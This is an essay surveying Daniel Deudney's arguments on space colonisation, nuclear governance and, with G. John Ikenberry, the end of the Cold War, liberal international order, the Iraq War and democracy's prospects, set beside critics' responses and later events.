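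Peter McCluskey, who counts himself among Deudney's adversaries, made a more damaging criticism on his blog (Bayesian Investor, *Book review*, 2023). He grants that about 95 per cent of the book is careful scholarship that describes the expansionists' views accurately, but he finds little support for the prediction that Deudney's policies would turn out better than theirs. Deudney identifies ways in which colonies could go wrong, but he does not show that the danger outweighs the protection they might offer against a catastrophe on Earth. His best defence is that the expansionists cannot measure these risks either, and that nobody could easily undo the settlement of other planets. That is a stronger argument for delaying settlement than for giving it up for good.

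### From 1983 to 2024

The 2024 chapter reuses the name and much of the programme of Deudney's last Worldwatch paper, *Whole Earth Security*. He still wants governments to regulate the most destructive weapons jointly and keep them out of areas beyond national territory, such as the oceans and orbit. His plan still relies on rivals being able to watch one another, which in 1983 mainly meant using satellites. By 2024 he also wanted governments to open their weapons laboratories, and to publish the results of weapons tests or conduct the tests together.

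Deudney's case for change had grown stronger since the 1983 paper. The best-known calculations of "nuclear winter", published a few months after it, indicated that soot from burning cities could block enough sunlight to ruin harvests for years, so a country might destroy itself by attacking even if nobody fired back. Deudney also had new evidence of how close the Cuban Missile Crisis had come to nuclear war, and he now worried about terrorists and other groups getting a nuclear weapon.

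Deudney also added a concern with unchecked rulers, which runs through *Bounding Power*. He calls present arrangements for launching nuclear weapons despotic and wants a launch to require the agreement of more than one authority. In the Global Governance Forum podcast *Daniel Deudney on Humankind's Nuclear Predicament* (2023), he compares these arrangements to filling a house with dynamite and giving one person permission to blow it up.

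The institutions he proposes are also more detailed. Countries would join a constitutional union with a right to leave, and would begin with a complete inventory of the plutonium and enriched uranium that bombs require. Deudney thinks the inventory is practical because the world's stock would roughly fill a school gymnasium. States without nuclear weapons could start parts of the system among themselves, which partly answers Craig's charge of American domination.

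He wants schools in every member country to teach the effects of nuclear war, and leaders to swear regular oaths to the union. He also suggests they might occasionally watch a real nuclear explosion from the closest safe distance. This idea is hard to reconcile with the test bans he recommends in the same chapter, and with his own account of how fallout turned people against testing.

In 1983 Deudney was lobbying for a treaty that both superpowers might conceivably have signed, but in 2024 he thought the prospects for arms control were dim. He claims only to summarise the case for remaking world order in the chapter, and leaves showing that it is better than the alternatives to a larger work, presumably the unfinished *Pax Atomica*.

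## What have Deudney and G. John Ikenberry argued together?

Deudney has written most of his work on American foreign policy with G. John Ikenberry, though he has written mostly alone about nuclear weapons and space. Ikenberry is a professor of politics and international affairs at Princeton, best known for *After Victory* (2001), a study of how the winners of major wars have built lasting international orders by limiting their own power. Both are liberal internationalists, who think democracies should seek security and prosperity through shared rules, institutions and alliances.

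Deudney and Ikenberry began working together at Princeton. In their earliest known joint article, *Soviet reform and the end of the Cold War*, Deudney and Ikenberry (1991) thanked three Princeton funders, including the energy and environment centre where Deudney held a postdoctoral post. The article came out in the *Review of International Studies* in July 1991, the year Deudney moved to Penn. Ikenberry later moved there too, partly because of Deudney, and in October 1997 The Daily Pennsylvanian reported that they were writing a book called *American System*. The book seems never to have come out, and most of their joint work is in articles. In 2023 they and the French scholar Karoline Postel-Vinay edited *Debating Worlds*, a collection on the rival accounts of modern history behind different ideas of world order.

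### The end of the Cold War

In "The International Sources of Soviet Change" (*International Security*, winter 1991–92), Deudney and Ikenberry rejected the view, held by many American conservatives, that Ronald Reagan won the Cold War by building up the armed forces and confronting the Soviet Union until it gave way. They gave a later version of their case in "The Unravelling of the Cold War Settlement" (*Survival*, 2009), arguing that Western restraint mattered more than Western pressure in ending the Cold War.

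For centuries Russia had faced hostile empires to its west, the last of them Nazi Germany. By the 1980s it faced a group of prosperous democracies whose alliances and institutions also restrained the United States. Mikhail Gorbachev could therefore withdraw from Eastern Europe without expecting NATO to take advantage. He also had something to gain, since he hoped that a reformed Soviet Union would join Western-led institutions and come to resemble the social democracies of northern Europe.

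Deudney and Ikenberry argue that nuclear weapons gave the United States and the Soviet Union a further reason to settle the Cold War. Reagan and Gorbachev had both come to distrust deterrence, and their arms treaties restricted both countries on equal terms, whereas earlier peace settlements had usually disarmed only the loser.

Other scholars give more weight to Soviet weakness. Brooks and Wohlforth, in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War*, argue that changes in global production put much more material pressure on Soviet policy than people had thought. In *The end of the Cold War after 20 years*, published in a special issue of *International Politics*, Deudney and Ikenberry (2011) set their own view beside those of William Wohlforth and of Henry Nau, who defends the Reagan interpretation. Deudney told Theory Talks that he had been arguing with and learning from both men for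 at least ten years.

Deudney and Ikenberry accept that a crisis inside the Soviet Union was a necessary condition. Economic decline explains why Soviet leaders wanted relief, but a weakening power might still have clung to its buffer states. The leaders' belief that the West would not attack helps explain why they let those states go. This explanation depends heavily on Gorbachev, because another Soviet leader might have seen the same West as a threat.

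In 2009 they also argued that the United States had broken much of the bargain by expanding NATO into former Soviet territory, abandoning the treaty limiting missile defences and promoting oil pipelines that bypassed Russia. They wanted Barack Obama to address these grievances before the old rivalry returned. It did return, with Russia seizing Crimea in 2014 and invading the rest of Ukraine in 2022. This bears out their warning, but it can't show that American concessions would have prevented either attack.

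### Why allies accepted American power

In *The nature and sources of liberal international order*, also in the *Review of International Studies*, Deudney and Ikenberry (1999) explained why they expected the Western alliance to last. Realists, by contrast, expected that once the Soviet threat had gone, NATO would weaken and Germany and Japan would become ordinary great powers again.

Deudney and Ikenberry argue that Western states practise "co-binding", in which they join institutions that restrain all of them. NATO protected Western Europe from the Soviet Union, but it also restrained Germany and committed the United States to the continent. Its members plan their forces together and share a military command, so leaving is much harder than leaving an ordinary alliance. The European Coal and Steel Community pooled the industries that France, Germany and their neighbours would have needed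 to fight one another.

Deudney and Ikenberry call American leadership "penetrated hegemony", meaning that allies can take part in the dominant state's politics and influence its decisions. The American government has many centres of power, most of them open to lobbying. Japanese companies used this access to shape American trade policy, while American companies had no comparable influence in Tokyo. Deudney and Ikenberry thought this imbalance helped the alliance because it compensated Japan for being the junior partner.

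Deudney and Ikenberry also answered the realist argument that states avoid trade when a rival might gain more from it. They argued that advanced economies gain so much from trade that governments have good reason to restrain their rivalry and protect it. They added that fortunes change so quickly from one industry to another that no government can be sure which country will gain more.

In the article, Deudney and Ikenberry offered a test of their theory, predicting that the Western order would probably not last if Germany and Japan became ordinary great powers again. The theory has held up fairly well so far. Both countries have rearmed considerably since 2022, but mainly within their alliances and without nuclear weapons.

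Other parts of the article fit later events less well. It described opponents of a tolerant, plural society as "a loud but small minority", but the anti-immigration party Alternative for Germany won about a fifth of the vote in Germany's 2025 national election. It also claimed that American openness spared allies from surprises, but Donald Trump's 2025 tariffs surprised many of them, even though they had as much access to Washington as before. Glaser (2019) objects more broadly that the idea of a liberal order concentrates on relations among its members and explains little about dealings with rivals outside it.

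The footnotes suggest what each author contributed to the article, citing Deudney's work on the early American union for co-binding and Ikenberry's work for America's postwar leadership. Ikenberry has continued to write about the US-led postwar order on his own, and in *The end of liberal international order?* (2018) he called the United States its "first citizen".

### The Iraq War

John Mearsheimer, Stephen Walt and several other realist scholars opposed the 2003 American invasion of Iraq and blame liberalism for it. In their view, the Soviet collapse left the United States with no rival to restrain it, so it could act on the liberal belief that only governments chosen by their people are legitimate. It expanded NATO, intervened in Somalia, Haiti and Kosovo, and then tried to impose democracy on Iraq. In "America's Liberal Illiberalism" (2007), Michael Desch argued that the country's liberal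 tradition had led to illiberal policies, including the war and the torture of terrorism suspects.

In *Realism, Liberalism and the Iraq War* (2017), Deudney and Ikenberry replied that the war was a realist one. They argued that Mearsheimer and Walt represent only one kind of realism, which holds that safety comes from a balance of power. Another kind holds that order comes from a single dominant state, and one of its leading theorists was Robert Gilpin, Deudney's teacher at Princeton. The war's main architects, Dick Cheney, Donald Rumsfeld and Paul Wolfowitz, had wanted to preserve American dominance since the early 1990s. A secret 1992 Pentagon paper, written mainly by Wolfowitz, set the goal of preventing any new rival from emerging.

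Iraq fitted this strategy because Saddam Hussein had invaded Kuwait and threatened the oil-rich monarchies that the United States protected without asking them to become democracies. A quick victory would also intimidate other hostile governments. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, officials feared that terrorists would obtain nuclear or biological weapons. Deudney and Ikenberry note that many liberals shared this fear but preferred to deal with it through arms control and broad coalitions. The two scholars think the Bush administration promoted democracy mainly to keep public support and to turn Iraq into a dependable ally.

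Deudney and Ikenberry wrongly claim that all three officials had publicly urged Saddam's overthrow for more than a decade before the invasion. In 1994 Cheney was still defending the decision to leave him in power after the 1991 Gulf War. Deudney had also told Theory Talks that the war was almost a textbook application of Mearsheimer's theory that powerful states try to dominate their region. That is unfair to Mearsheimer, because his theory is about a state's own region, and the Persian Gulf is outside the United States' region.

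Porter (2018), in *Iraq: a liberal war after all*, answered Deudney and Ikenberry directly. He argued that the war's supporters had wanted to transform the whole region from the beginning, and did not invent this aim after failing to find the weapons. Modern War Institute, in a review of Porter's later book *Blunder*, added that Wolfowitz does not fit the description of a realist. In H-Diplo's *Roundtable 13-7*, Alena Drieschova pointed out that most American liberals supported the war while most European liberals opposed it. This makes it hard to blame liberalism in general for the war, but it also undercuts Deudney and Ikenberry's claim that most liberal internationalists opposed it. Deudney had been more careful in 2013, when he made this claim only about academics and admitted that some liberals in the policy world had supported the war.

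Porter's evidence weakens the idea that democracy was mainly a selling point. But it does not show that the administration would have fought for democracy in a country without oil, a history of seeking banned weapons or a record of attacking its neighbours. Washington's long friendship with the Gulf monarchies suggests it would not have. Liberal hopes probably made the war more ambitious and easier to sell, but the desire for dominance better explains why Iraq was the target.

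The argument resumed in 2021, when Deudney and Ikenberry published "Misplaced Restraint" in *Survival*. They criticised the Quincy Institute, a think tank that opposes American military intervention, and its allies among libertarians, realists and the anti-imperialist left. According to The National Interest's *The Plight of the Foreign Policy Realists*, they thought these groups were so intent on avoiding another Iraq that they misunderstood why American policy had succeeded in the twentieth century. A month after the Taliban took Kabul, the Quincy Institute's *Vindicating Realist Internationalism* (2021) replied that Iraq, Libya and Afghanistan had proved the critics of intervention right. The institute also denied belonging to an ideological bloc, saying it could agree with libertarians about war without sharing their domestic programme.

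### Will liberal democracy last?

By 2009 some writers thought that China and Russia had found a lasting way to combine capitalism with autocracy. Robert Kagan wanted the democracies to form a league against them. The historian Azar Gat argued that Nazi Germany and imperial Japan had lost the Second World War because they lacked territory and industry, so their defeat did not prove that dictatorship was inefficient.

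Deudney and Ikenberry argued in *The myth of the autocratic revival* (2009), an article in *Foreign Affairs*, that autocracy was not making a comeback. They blamed the Axis defeat partly on dictatorship, because nobody could stop Hitler from attacking the Soviet Union and then declaring war on the United States, and Japan's army and navy ran incompatible production systems. They expected capitalism to push China and Russia towards democracy because richer and better-educated people want a say in government, businesses need independent courts, and a complex economy creates more competing interests than one party can easily represent. They also argued that autocrats receive bad information because their subordinates fear giving them bad news. In their example, secrecy among Chinese officials in 2003 turned a manageable SARS outbreak into an international crisis.

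Deudney and Ikenberry therefore advised Western governments to draw China and Russia into international institutions rather than contain them. Their main prediction, that both countries would become democracies, is hard to disprove because they set no date for it. But they also wrote that both countries were already moving in a liberal direction, and later events contradicted this. China abolished its limit on presidential terms in 2018, and Russia changed its constitution in 2020 so that Vladimir Putin could stay in office until 2036.

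Deudney and Ikenberry had meanwhile begun to pay more attention to the democracies' own failings. In "Democratic Internationalism", a 2012 working paper for the Council on Foreign Relations, they argued that the United States was becoming less exceptional and should learn from other democracies. As Deudney summarised it for Theory Talks, the United States should lead more by solving its own problems, reduce the inequality caused by deregulated capitalism, and give rising powers more authority in global institutions.

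In *Liberal World* (*Foreign Affairs*, July/August 2018), Deudney and Ikenberry admitted that China and Russia had "dashed all hopes" of a quick move to democracy. They still expected the international order to survive, even with Trump in the White House, because too many farmers, companies and officials depended on its institutions for politicians to dismantle them easily. Most of those institutions also did not require their members to be democracies. The Soviet Union had signed arms control treaties and helped to eradicate smallpox, and autocracies had joined the Paris climate agreement.

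| Expectation in 2018 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Britain would struggle to leave the European Union and would lose output if it did | Britain left in 2020 after long negotiations; its Office for Budget Responsibility estimates a long-run productivity loss of about 4 per cent |
| Trump would revise trade agreements and not destroy them | A similar agreement replaced NAFTA in 2020, but Trump put new tariffs on Canada and Mexico in 2025 |
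| Rivalry with China would lead Washington to expand its alliances | The United States, Britain and Australia formed the AUKUS security partnership in 2021 |
| Other countries would keep up projects that the United States had left | The Trans-Pacific trade pact survived, and Britain joined it in 2024 |
| Nuclear competition might escape regulation without American leadership | The treaty on intermediate-range missiles ended in 2019, and New START, the last treaty limiting long-range weapons, expired in February 2026 |

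The article was more accurate about institutions than about voters. Deudney and Ikenberry thought it unrealistic to expect "a few years of nationalist demagoguery" to undo liberalism, and they predicted that populists would provoke resistance. Joe Biden's victory in 2020 seemed to support them, and in July 2021 they published "The Intellectual Foundations of the Biden Revolution" in *Foreign Policy*. But Trump returned to office in 2025 and again withdrew the United States from the Paris agreement.

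Democracy has also lost ground worldwide. By 2025 the Varieties of Democracy project, which rates political systems, counted 45 countries moving towards autocracy and only 29 full democracies. Levitsky and Way (2023) are more hopeful in *Democracy's Surprising Resilience*, because the great majority of countries that became democracies between 1975 and 2000 have remained so. Both findings can be true, because a democracy can deteriorate for years without collapsing. But Deudney and Ikenberry relied on democracies' record of recovering from crises, and lasting recoveries seem to have become rarer.

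Their critics doubt that liberal ideas and institutions deserve so much credit. Allison's *The Myth of the Liberal Order* (2018), published in the same issue as "Liberal World", attributes the long peace among the great powers to the balance between the United States and the Soviet Union, and later to American dominance. Kagan argues in Brookings' *Is Democracy in Decline?* that forms of government tend to spread with the power of the countries that practise them. Deudney and Ikenberry expect democracy to outlast American dominance, which will be difficult if Kagan is right.

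The survival of international institutions may also do less for liberalism than Deudney and Ikenberry hoped. They thought institutions open to autocracies would provide a foundation for more liberal ones later. In Democracy Paradox's *Alexander Cooley and Alexander Dukalskis Fear Autocracies Are Hijacking the International Order* (2026), the two political scientists describe authoritarian governments using money and influence to change sport, the media and consumer behaviour, even in countries that remain democracies. Under this kind of pressure, an order can keep its institutions and most of its members and still become much less liberal.
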